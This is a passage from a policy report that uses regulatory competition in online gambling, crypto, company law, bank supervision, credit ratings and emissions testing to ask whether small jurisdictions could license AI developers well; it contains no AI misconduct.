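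The journalists chose which applications to examine, so their findings don't show how common this was. But the assessors evidently knew what to ask, and the licensor failed later, when it had to turn a paying applicant away. An AI licensor could also hire excellent model testers and still fail to reject paying applicants.

A Berlin hacker says she got the leaked documents from the authority's database, and the authority confirmed that someone had gained unauthorised access to its portal, according to Știrile ProTV's *O scurgere masivă de date, „Casino Secrets”, dezvăluie mecanismele interne*. A regulator that licensed AI developers could suffer a similar leak. It would hold descriptions of the developers' security and of dangerous things their models can do, and a spy might find it easier to steal these from a small regulator than from the developers themselves.

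### Where the displaced casinos went

Many operators left Curaçao when the reform began, most of them for Anjouan, according to Play the Game. Anjouan is an island in the Comoros, an Indian Ocean state whose ship registry ranks near the bottom in European inspections. The Bristol study also found that the web pages for verifying Anjouan licences look almost the same as those of some of Curaçao's old master licensees, which suggests that some licence sellers moved with their customers.

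A Curaçao licence costs about £80,000 and an Anjouan licence £19,000 to £20,000, according to Newmoney's *Διαδικτυακός τζόγος*. Mondaq's *Curaçao vs Nevis vs Anjouan* (2026), a comparison written to help operators choose a jurisdiction, gives a smaller price difference.

| | Curaçao | Nevis | Anjouan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of a casino licence | €47,450 a year | €28,000 | €17,828 |
| Time to get it | About 6 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
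| Compliance requirements | Higher | Moderate | Minimal |
| Reputation with banks | Strong | Moderate to strong | Moderate |

These are a marketer's ratings, not measurements, but they show what buyers think they are paying for. The marketer lists "minimal" compliance as a feature of the product.

Anjouan had fewer than 500 licensees at one point in 2025, passed 1,000 that autumn and had more than 1,300 by February 2026. By October it had about 1,500, according to The Week's *The great offshore gamble*, so growth had slowed to roughly 200 in eight months. That fits Play the Game's report in April that the flight from Curaçao had stopped and partly reversed over the previous six months. Banks and payment companies may be part of the reason, since they increasingly look at a casino's licence and ownership before accepting it as a customer. If so, this was a small race to the top, but nobody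 seems to have followed individual operators from one register to the other, and many of Anjouan's licensees may never have been in Curaçao.

Anjouan's licences may not be legal. A senior official at the central bank of the Comoros told The Irish Times that the country does not authorise gambling and that Anjouan's offshore authority issues licences illegally (*Gambling site promoted by Irish tipster uses ‘fraudulent licence’*, 2026). Separatists founded that authority after declaring the island independent in 1997, according to an investigation by Australia's ABC, carried by NZCity. Play the Game's *The enabler behind Anjouan’s offshore licensing* (2026) reports that as many as three private companies have claimed to be the island's licensing authority, and that most of the revenue goes to foreigners. The Comorian government has asked Britain to help it shut down the licensing business.

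The main surviving seller, Anjouan Gaming, told its critics that its licences are not meant for global use and cannot override other countries' rules, according to Focus Gaming News' *Anjouan gambling regulator responds to global criticism of licensing regime*. Anjouan Gaming issued stricter obligations in January 2026. Industry sources told Play the Game that they saw no sign of enforcement, and a handful of staff could hardly audit more than a thousand companies.

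Casinos still buy these licences because they reassure customers and give banks and payment companies an excuse if a casino turns out to be laundering money. Frontier developers are too well known for a licence like Anjouan's to shield them from scrutiny. But a corporate buyer's compliance department might want a licence on file as the same kind of excuse, and developers would then have a reason to look for the cheapest one it accepts.

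### Britain's point-of-consumption rule

Britain used to rely on other jurisdictions' online gambling licences. Under the Gambling Act 2005, online operators could advertise to British customers if they were licensed in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar or a few white-listed places, such as Alderney and the Isle of Man. Only operators with key equipment in Great Britain needed a British licence, so most of the online market was outside the Gambling Commission's control, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Proportionality challenge to new gambling laws rejected* (2014).

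The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 replaced this with a point-of-consumption rule, which covered any operator whose services people could use in Great Britain.

Gibraltar's gambling association challenged the rule in court, arguing that it breached EU law on the freedom to provide services. The association proposed a passport instead, which would let Britain keep relying on foreign supervision. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* reported that the High Court found this proposal would not meet the government's legitimate objectives and would be neither effective nor achievable. The rule took effect on 1 November 2014, according to Out-Law News' *High Court rejects legal challenge against reforms to remote gambling regime* (2014).

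The association also challenged a new 15 per cent tax that operators owed on bets by British customers (Out-Law News, *Legal challenge against remote gambling tax in the UK falters*). It lost again when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that business between Gibraltar and the United Kingdom was not trade between member states, so the freedom to provide services did not apply (CMS, *GBGA challenge to place of consumption tax*).

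The large operators took British licences and stayed in the British market, and several also kept their Gibraltar offices and licences. A Gibraltar licence alone no longer gave access to British customers, but Gibraltar still had trained staff, low taxes and a regulator the industry knew.

Britain could now impose its own standards on all of them. It banned gambling with credit cards in 2020 and made licensees join Gamstop, a service through which people can exclude themselves from every licensed site at once. It also fined firms that operated from Gibraltar, including 888, which had to pay £7.8 million in 2017 because more than 7,000 customers who had excluded themselves could still gamble. Neither Gibraltar's supervision nor three years of British supervision had prevented that failure. Comparable figures from before 2014 don't exist, so the fines can't show how much standards rose.

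Some firms ignore the rule and still reach British customers. Websites including Velobet and Mystake averaged 2.3 million British visitors a month between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Investigate Europe's *European gambling group linked to unlicensed online casinos in the UK*. One company ran most of these sites under a Curaçao licence, and some customers had thousands in their accounts that they could not withdraw. SBC News (2026) found that five casinos a comparison site recommended to people avoiding Gamstop all had the same Anjouan licence. Taxes probably help such sites compete, since Britain raised its duty on online casino games to 40 per cent in April 2026 and unlicensed casinos don't pay it.

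A frontier developer is more like 888 than like Velobet. It wants large companies as customers and needs banks, cloud contracts and investors, so it would probably obey a point-of-consumption rule in a large market.

But the rule suits gambling better than AI. A British gambler loses money in Britain, so a rule about British customers covers most of the harm to British people. With AI, a criminal could attack a hospital in Leeds using a model sold in a country with no such rule. The developer's British licence would cover only its British sales unless Parliament wrote conditions about sales elsewhere.

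### Malta's protection against foreign judgments

Malta has more than 300 licensed gambling operators, and many of them long argued that EU law let them serve the whole Union on a Maltese licence. Austrian and German players sued to recover their losses on the grounds that the operators had no licence in the players' own countries, and many won. These players often had to enforce the judgments in Malta, where the operators kept their money.

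EU members normally enforce one another's civil judgments, except those that are manifestly contrary to public policy. In June 2023 Malta used that exception to protect its gambling licensees. Article 56A of its Gaming Act, often called Bill 55, requires Maltese courts to refuse enforcement if a foreign judgment treats a gambling service as illegal when Maltese law allows it. Micallef Grimaud and Formosa (2026), in *Malta's Gaming Sector*, explain that parliament feared unfounded claims, some backed by litigation investors, would undermine the Maltese licence. They also report the regulator's position that the article is not a blanket ban on enforcement.

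Maltese courts have sided with gambling operators against players' refund claims in at least two cases. Mondaq's *Article 56A In Action* reports that one court refused to enforce an Austrian order to repay a player about €488,000. In January 2026 another court reached a similar result from EU law alone, and noted that players reclaim their losses while keeping their winnings. That is a reasonable objection to the refund claims, but an Austrian court could consider it too.

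The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta in June 2025. It was still studying Malta's reply the following February, according to PressGiochi's *McGrath (Ce): “In corso analisi dei documenti forniti da Malta* (2026). In April 2026 Nicholas Emiliou, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, called the Maltese provision manifestly incompatible with the rules on enforcing judgments, according to PressGiochi's *Gioco online, AG UE Emiliou* (2026). He also thought the court should not answer the question, because the underlying case was about whether a lawyer had been careless in giving an opinion on the Maltese law. The court agreed that it should not answer and dismissed the reference on 19 November, leaving the law's validity undecided, according to EU-Infothek's *Bill 55 Urteil des EuGH lässt zentrale Rechtsfrage weiter offen* (2026).

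The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) may settle the matter in another case. In October 2026, Malta's Court of Appeal sent it seven questions in a dispute over €40,536 that an Austrian player had lost on the PokerStars site. One is whether public policy can include protecting the gambling industry as a private economic activity, according to The Legal 500's *Malta’s Court Of Appeal Refers Gaming Judgment Enforcement Questions To The CJEU* (2026).

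Meanwhile players have found other ways to pursue operators. In January 2026 the Court of Justice held, in an Austrian player's suit against an operator's directors, that the law of the player's home country generally governs such claims. In another case Emiliou suggested that Article 56A might help a player freeze an operator's accounts in other member states, because it makes recovery in Malta doubtful, according to PressGiochi's *Le licenze maltesi scricchiolano* (2026). Some courts have favoured the operators. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in July that the lack of a Dutch licence did not make old gambling contracts void, according to Mondaq's *Dutch Supreme Court Closes One Door On Gambling Player Claims*.

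Malta's law has a practical effect that El Salvador's clause on exported AI probably lacks, because Malta's licensees keep money within reach of Maltese courts. A developer with only an office in Gibraltar would gain little from a similar law there, since its victims could collect in California. The developer would gain much more if it moved its parent company and cash there. A strict requirement for local presence would give the licensor more power over the developer, but could also make it harder for foreign victims to collect damages.

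### The Bahamas and FTX

The Bahamas passed its Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act in 2020 to attract crypto firms and supervise them. FTX, then one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, incorporated a Bahamian company in July 2021. The company had its licence by September, according to International Business Times' *Bahamas Securities Regulator Freezes Assets of Beleaguered FTX Exchange* (2022).

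FTX would have scored well on a test of local presence. Its headquarters were in Nassau, its founder Sam Bankman-Fried lived there, and the Bahamian prime minister attended the groundbreaking for its new campus. None of this revealed that FTX was letting Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, take billions of dollars of customers' money.

Little is public about how closely the Securities Commission of The Bahamas supervised the company before the collapse. Its newsletter for that month, *SCB Brief Volume 3 Issue 11* (2022), mentions a presentation on the "early success" of the 2020 law. On 9 November 2022, according to later court filings, the commission learned of the transfers to Alameda from Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's Bahamian company. By then customers were already rushing to withdraw their money.

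The commission then acted fast, suspending the licence on 10 November and asking the Supreme Court to put the company into provisional liquidation (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, *SCB Issues Statement on Transfer Motion*, 2022). Two days later, under a court order, it had the company's digital assets moved to a wallet it controlled (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, *SCB Assumes Control of Assets of FTX Digital Markets Ltd*, 2022). By 14 November the court had approved two accountants from PwC to join the first liquidator (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, *Securities Commission Update on FTX*, 2022). The company's entry in the commission's register, dated 12 November, lists the post of compliance officer as vacant (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, *Register of Digital Asset Businesses*, 2022). The post may have been empty for only a few days, since people were leaving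 FTX rapidly, so the vacancy may be less damning than it looks.

The commission also supervised only part of FTX, which consisted of more than a hundred companies. The company behind its international exchange was incorporated in Antigua, and Alameda was a separate firm. A regulator that examined only the Bahamian company's books could have missed a shortfall elsewhere in the group. After the collapse, the Bahamian liquidators and FTX's new American managers spent months disputing whose courts should control which assets.

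Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money again from February 2023, while most of the group's other customers waited far longer. Japan had tightened its rules after large thefts from exchanges there, and required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. The same people ran the whole group, so the difference in rules probably explains much of the difference in outcome. But Japan was also protecting its own residents, while the Bahamian licence mostly covered customers abroad.

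In 2024 the Bahamas replaced the 2020 law with a stricter one that says more about how firms must hold customers' assets.

### Gibraltar and Bermuda

Gibraltar and Bermuda also introduced crypto licences early, both in 2018, but they were more selective. Gibraltar made firms show that they met nine principles, including honesty, adequate funds and protection of customers' assets, and it has licensed only a few firms at a time. It had already been selective in gambling, preferring established operators to start-ups.

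Bermuda has three classes of licence for crypto firms. A firm can test an idea with a few customers under the first, operate for a limited period under the second, and move to a full licence once the Bermuda Monetary Authority is satisfied. Licensees must direct their business from a head office on the island. This staged approach has some appeal for AI, because a licensor could learn how a developer behaves before granting it a full licence.

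Neither territory has had a disaster like FTX, as one would expect if their older financial businesses make them careful about scandals.

But the evidence is thin. A selective licensor has fewer licensees that can fail, and it may have been lucky about which firms applied. Even so, Bermuda had licensed a subsidiary of BlockFi, a crypto lender that went bankrupt later in the same month as FTX.

Small jurisdictions would also find it harder to be selective with so few AI developers. Gibraltar could turn away a casino because another would soon apply.

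### The EU's crypto passport

Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a crypto firm authorised by one member state's supervisor can operate throughout the EU, and the other supervisors have only limited powers to stop it. The rules for exchanges and similar firms took effect on 30 December 2024. Firms already operating lawfully under national rules could continue until mid-2026 at the latest while they applied for authorisation, as Hogan Lovells explains, and some member states allowed less time.

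An exchange therefore had a reason to seek the supervisor that would approve it fastest. Malta had licensed crypto firms under its own law since 2018, so it was well placed to act quickly, and it began issuing the new authorisations within weeks.

Other supervisors soon became worried. In April 2025 the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which includes all the national supervisors, ordered a review of how Malta had authorised one firm, which ESMA did not name. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the reviewers found the Maltese supervisor well resourced and engaged, but found weaknesses in how it had assessed the application. It fully met expectations on staffing and organisation and largely met them on supervision. It only partially met them on authorisation, because it had approved the firm with several "material issues" unresolved, according to BusinessNow.mt.

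The Malta Financial Services Authority welcomed the report, stressing in its press release (MFSA, 2025) that the authority was largely meeting expectations overall and that this supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. A supervisor that has to advertise its jurisdiction will naturally describe a mixed report this way. The unresolved issues matter more, because customers in 26 other countries could use the firm from the day Malta approved it.

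In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian supervisors jointly objected that national authorities were applying the regulation too inconsistently. They wanted ESMA to supervise the most important crypto firms directly, and tighter rules on firms that send European customers' business to platforms outside the EU. The head of the French authority said France might refuse to accept another country's passport, though she admitted this would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. Malta's supervisor argued that centralising supervision would add bureaucracy and make Europe less competitive.

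The European Commission sided with the critics, and in December 2025 it proposed moving supervision of crypto firms from national authorities to ESMA. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments, so national supervisors kept their powers in the meantime.

Other European supervisors caught Malta's weak decision within months, far faster than Curaçao's critics managed, but one review of one authorisation doesn't show that the passport caused a race to the bottom. The supervisors share a rulebook and could demand to see Malta's files. Small jurisdictions that licensed AI developers under a mutual passport would need a similar right to examine one another's decisions, preferably before the licence took effect everywhere.

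### What preceded reform and decline

Other gambling licensors have become stricter recently. After the Isle of Man discovered that a group of Chinese criminals had used its licensing system for fraud, police raided premises and the island revoked several licences. According to Play the Game, the island feared that international assessors would classify it as a high-risk jurisdiction, which would have been catastrophic for its banks. Gambling is one of the island's largest industries, but the risk to its banks gave it a reason to act, so dependence on fees does not always make a licensor lenient.

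Timor-Leste suspended its online gambling licences after a UN agency warned that criminal networks were exploiting them, according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *UNODC Release Southeast Asia and the Pacific Organised Crime Threat Alert* (2025). The Philippines, which is not a small jurisdiction, outlawed its offshore gambling operators in November 2024. As many as 150,000 Chinese workers had come to staff them, and some were enslaved, tortured or murdered. The government acted on harm in its own capital, a pressure that licensors don't face when the harm falls abroad.

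Outsiders examined the licensors before most of these reforms, but scrutiny alone was not enough to bring reform. Journalists, academics and the Comorian government have all exposed Anjouan, and its register kept growing. The companies that sell its licences have no banks on the island to protect and no Dutch government loans to lose. In Curaçao and the Isle of Man, outsiders could threaten money or banking that the licensor needed. Britain didn't have to persuade Gibraltar, because it controlled access to the customers.

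Sub-licensing has the clearest record of lowering standards. In Curaçao, and in a cruder form in Anjouan, the company that decided whether to grant a licence also kept the fee and bore almost none of the consequences of a bad decision. The case against the EU's passport for crypto firms rests mainly on one hurried authorisation in Malta. Malta's law on foreign judgments is better evidence about fee dependence, because its defenders openly say it protects the value of the licence.

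These are case histories, with no control group. Curaçao faced Dutch conditions, scandals and financial pressure at about the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most or whether one alone would have been enough. Journalists also write about licensors that fail or reform, and seldom about those that have supervised their licensees well for twenty years. Bermuda and Gibraltar may be such places, or their worst licensees may not have failed yet.

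## What do studies that measured competing regulators find?

Curaçao's history can't show whether its licensing system made casinos worse or just attracted bad ones. To tell these apart, researchers need many similar companies under different overseers, or one company that answers to two overseers in turn. They have found such cases in company law, banking, credit ratings and pollution testing, but not in AI. In most of them, examiners who depended on the people they examined were more lenient. Company law is the main exception, probably in part because it affects investors who can protect themselves.

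### Is a company worth more under Delaware law?

American states compete for companies by changing their company law, which anyone can read before buying a share. Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere if Winter was right that this competition serves shareholders, and less if Cary was right. Most studies compare companies by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their approximate replacement cost.

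Romano found in 1985 that states that relied more on incorporation taxes were quicker to adopt new company laws, which supports her argument about Delaware's dependence on that revenue. She also found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies reincorporated in another state, usually Delaware. But companies often reincorporate because they plan acquisitions or want to resist a takeover, so the price rises may have reflected those plans as well as the new state's law.

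Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, found that Delaware companies had a significantly higher Tobin's Q than companies of similar size, profitability and industry incorporated elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which may explain their higher value, since shareholders usually gain from a bid.

Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, later found the effect only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, showed no Delaware effect in any year from 1991 to 2002. He estimated the benefit in the early 1990s at about a tenth of Daines's figure. In an earlier draft, Subramanian (2002) suggested that Delaware had lost its advantage because its courts came to let boards refuse takeovers much as other states did. Another possibility was that companies had begun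 paying managers in shares, which made the law less important.

A third study, by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, found that Delaware companies were worth less than others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) explains that this study covered mostly large companies, while Daines's result came mainly from small ones. It also warns that these studies rarely test particular laws. They compare company values by place of incorporation and assume that the law accounts for the difference.

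Better companies may also choose Delaware in the first place. If so, any premium is the most the law could contribute, as *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell's *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002) raised the same selection problem and objected that the effect fluctuated over time. Rhee (2023) concludes that "there was never a race for quality", arguing that a premium would have been obvious long ago if Delaware's law were materially better.

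There is little sign that lax company law hurts shareholders either. Nevada has protected directors and officers from most shareholder lawsuits since 2001, so its companies should be worth less if Cary was right. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, Eldar (2017) finds no convincing evidence that incorporating there lowers share prices, and cites a study in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than others. Perhaps some companies gain more from avoiding lawsuits than their shareholders lose by giving up the right to sue. Selection is a problem here too, because companies that choose Nevada may differ from those that don't.

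Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar, among others, doubt that states compete for charters. They argued in 2002 that states other than Delaware would earn little extra tax by attracting public companies. If they were right, the studies compared Delaware, the dominant seller of charters, with states that were barely trying to sell them. That description has been less accurate since 2024.

### Delaware's response to departures

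In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's roughly $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk urged other companies to leave the state, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to reincorporate in Texas, which opened specialised business courts the same year. Some other companies chose Nevada, and lawyers called the movement "DExit".

In 2024, Delaware's courts ruled in a case about Match Group that a company dealing with its own controlling shareholder could avoid close review by a judge only if both its independent directors and its other shareholders approved the deal. In March 2025, the state enacted Senate Bill 21, which makes either approval enough for most such deals, although taking a company private still requires both. The law also limits shareholders' demands to see company records. Its purpose, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026), was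 to counter any notion of a wave of companies moving their legal home out of Delaware, known as "DExit".

Academic critics asked whether the legislature could take these powers from the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company cases (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 27 February 2026 that it could. Law firms, which advise the companies concerned, welcomed the decision. Debevoise expected it to make transactions easier to plan (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026), and Klehr said the law restored predictability after the Match Group ruling (*Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*, 2026). In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues (2026) grouped the decision with two other recent rulings that protected Delaware's pro-business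 reputation.

More predictable law may also benefit shareholders, and it is hard to tell from share prices whether they lost, because investors knew about the bill for weeks before it passed. But Delaware's response counts against the idea that a licensor with a lot of revenue to protect will stay strict. Having that revenue to protect makes a licensor attentive to whoever decides where the fees go. Delaware had more to lose than any other state, and after a few well-known departures it gave managers and controlling shareholders more protection.

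### Two examiners for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measures how differently two examiners apply the same rules to the same bank, whereas company law studies compare written rules.

American banks can choose a national or a state charter, so comparing banks under different supervisors raises the selection problem again. A 1994 law made it possible to avoid that problem. To reduce paperwork, federal and state examiners began taking turns at state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The federal examiner came from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The bank couldn't choose who came next, and the schedule didn't depend on its financial health.

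After each visit, the examiners rated the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings given from 1996 to 2010. If the two kinds of examiner were equally strict, each should have issued about half the downgrades and half the upgrades.

| Federal examiner alternating with the state | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
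| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both together | 62% | 45% |

The gap was widest in the rating for the quality of a bank's management, which depends most on examiners' judgement. Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits under federal examiners, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal visit, which suggests that they expected federal examiners to be stricter.

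Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the stricter ratings were accurate by looking at what happened to the banks later. If a bank's federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual, it was 40 per cent more likely to become a problem bank (one rated 4 or 5). The gap between federal and state ratings was also wider in states with more bank failures, and in states whose banks repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis.

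Agarwal and colleagues think it unlikely that a cheap state examination catches routine faults and a thorough federal one catches the rest. State examiners often upgraded banks that federal examiners had just downgraded, which they would have no reason to do if their role were to catch routine faults. They were also most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks most needed watching. When the rotation replaced annual examinations by both regulators, ratings improved and banks held slightly less capital.

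The study's data leave out national banks, though state-chartered banks made up a large part of the industry. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* counted 4,193 state-chartered banks under the FDIC in 2012 and 826 under the Federal Reserve, against 1,333 national banks. The rotation also applied only to banks already rated 1 or 2, most of them small. Leniency was not randomly assigned to states, so something else may explain the extra failures. Even if leniency caused them, the best number of failures is not zero. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

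Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were corrupt or hoped for jobs at the banks. Local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor, and a shortage of money and trained staff explained some of it. An honest AI licensor could have both problems. If Gibraltar required a developer to bring 200 jobs, its inspectors would know that suspending the developer's license might hurt the local economy.

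Some of the losses from lenient bank supervision fall outside the state. Depositors have little reason to check how strict the examiner is because they are insured, and when a bank fails, a national fund covers their losses. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 after its two federal regulators disagreed and delayed acting. It would have exhausted the fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken it over.

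### Banks that changed regulator

The rotation study measured leniency among examiners the banks had not picked, but banks have some choice of regulator because they can change charter or move to another state. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were. State banking departments also advertise their "accessibility" as a reason to take a state charter.

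Switching regulators may still be harmless, or even useful. The economist Richard Rosen reported in 2003 that banks that switched tended to earn higher returns afterwards without becoming more likely to fail. A bank that has changed its business may be better suited to a regulator that knows the new business. But Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, later found that regulators rated incoming banks better than similar banks they already supervised. Both findings could be true if most banks switch for ordinary reasons and receive slightly generous ratings when they arrive.

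Countrywide Financial, a very large mortgage lender, switched regulators for a less ordinary reason. In 2007 it left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks. The Comptroller's office had begun scrutinising its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. Countrywide nearly collapsed within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. But it had made many of its bad loans before the switch, so the case is much better evidence of why companies shop for regulators than of how much damage this does.

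The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Senate investigators later reported that Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Companies that issue bonds pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Fitch, a smaller rival, issued less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that difference to compare the two older agencies' ratings where they faced more or less competition.

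The study found that, from 1995 to 2006, credit ratings rose where Fitch had more of the market. When Fitch's share grew by 14 percentage points, the average rating rose by as much as if one company in five had moved up one rating step. After the study adjusted for each company's finances and lasting differences between companies, the estimate fell to one in nine and the statistical support weakened.

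The higher ratings were also less informative. Companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ones where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. These figures come from one version of the analysis, which used only S&P's ratings, but bond prices showed a similar decline in how informative the ratings were.

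Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies took less care because competition had reduced their future profits. This is the franchise value argument, with some data to support it. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so the simpler explanation, that issuers shopped for the most lenient agency, is less likely.

But Fitch might have grown in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting its growth from its market share in 1995, and got similar results. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different correction for unseen differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, which leaves the most-cited evidence on reputation and competition in some doubt.

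Studies of other ratings markets give mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS seemed lenient itself. Pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurers' ratings in which a second agency made the ratings more informative. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, whose customers are the investors who use their forecasts. A strict AI licensor might similarly benefit from competition if insurers or buyers paid its fees, but developers would normally pay them.

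### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The state sets the rules and the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can offer an easier test and hope to get their repair work as well.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each additional competitor had less effect than the one before, but even the sixth had some. New garages were the most lenient. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

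These are associations, and drivers in busy areas might own cleaner cars. But that wouldn't explain why the association was stronger for cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic can fake a tailpipe test on an older car by testing a different vehicle in its place, while newer cars have an onboard computer that records faults. An AI licensor could similarly be more lenient in judging a developer's safety culture than in checking whether it had run a specified test.

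Stricter emissions limits may not help much if the same garages still do the testing. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect, though drivers could hardly have repaired so many by then.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds that garages in Chile began misreporting emissions test results as soon as they had competitors. Giving each local market to a single company lowered the pass rate and permanently reduced emissions without making the service worse. Companies still competed to win each market, but drivers could no longer switch to another company after failing a test.

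A large country could copy this by recognising one AI licensor for a fixed term and inviting others to bid for the next. The Chilean and New York results suggest that cutting the number of licensors from twenty to ten would achieve little, because the first few rivals cause most of the damage. A single licensor might still be lenient with a developer that supplied most of its income. A garage doesn't have this problem because its income comes from thousands of customers.

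### A trial that changed who paid the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits them three times a year and reports their emissions to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements at most factories, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

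In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose half of the factories for a different system, in which each factory was randomly assigned an auditor and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

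Under the old system, auditors reported in 29 per cent of audits that a factory met a standard when it did not. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. False passes were 80 per cent less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors.

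The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for factories far above the limit, so honest reports exposed those factories to severe penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had an effect of its own. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, random assignment makes this the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these studies. The result also fits the emissions tests, in which examiners became less honest when customers could switch to another examiner.

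### Who can respond to a lenient examiner?

The studies differ both in what became more lenient and in who bore the loss.

| Setting | What varied | Who loses if it is weak | How they can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charters | Written law | Shareholders | Pay less for the shares |
| Bank supervision | Enforcement of identical rules | The deposit insurer and other banks | Charge more, or send their own examiners |
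| Credit ratings | Judgement of the borrower | Bondholders | Demand a higher yield |
| Emissions tests | Enforcement | People who breathe the air | Hardly at all |
| Gujarat audits | Truthfulness of reports | People who live near the factories | Through the regulator |

Winter argued that investors punish companies for weak charters. If he is right, that may explain why economists have found so little lasting difference in value between companies incorporated in different states. Bondholders can protect themselves too, though less well, because they see the rating but not how the agency reached it. A child with asthma in New York can't protect herself from lax emissions testing, because she has no say in where her neighbour gets his car tested.

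Who loses from lax regulation may not explain all the results, because company charters also differ from the other cases in being public documents, while leniency in an inspection is hard to see. No study varied visibility and who loses separately. A bad AI licence would have both disadvantages, because its leniency would be hard to see and many of the people at risk would be bystanders.

If two AI licensors examined the same developers in alternate years, outsiders could in principle identify the more lenient one, as Agarwal and colleagues did with bank regulators. But if one licensor issued 62 per cent of the downgrades, as federal bank examiners did, outsiders would need about 130 downgrades to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the difference from luck at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If ten developers each received one rating a year and a fifth of those ratings were downgrades,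 reaching 130 would take 65 years.

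## Can a licensor test track record, standards and local presence?

Outsiders would need 65 years to tell a lenient AI licensor from a strict one, and the licensor has a similar shortage of evidence when it judges developers. Some of its three criteria are much harder to check than others. An accountant could verify a developer's local payroll in a day, while specialists might study a model for months and still disagree about whether it was safe to release.

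### How much a clean record shows

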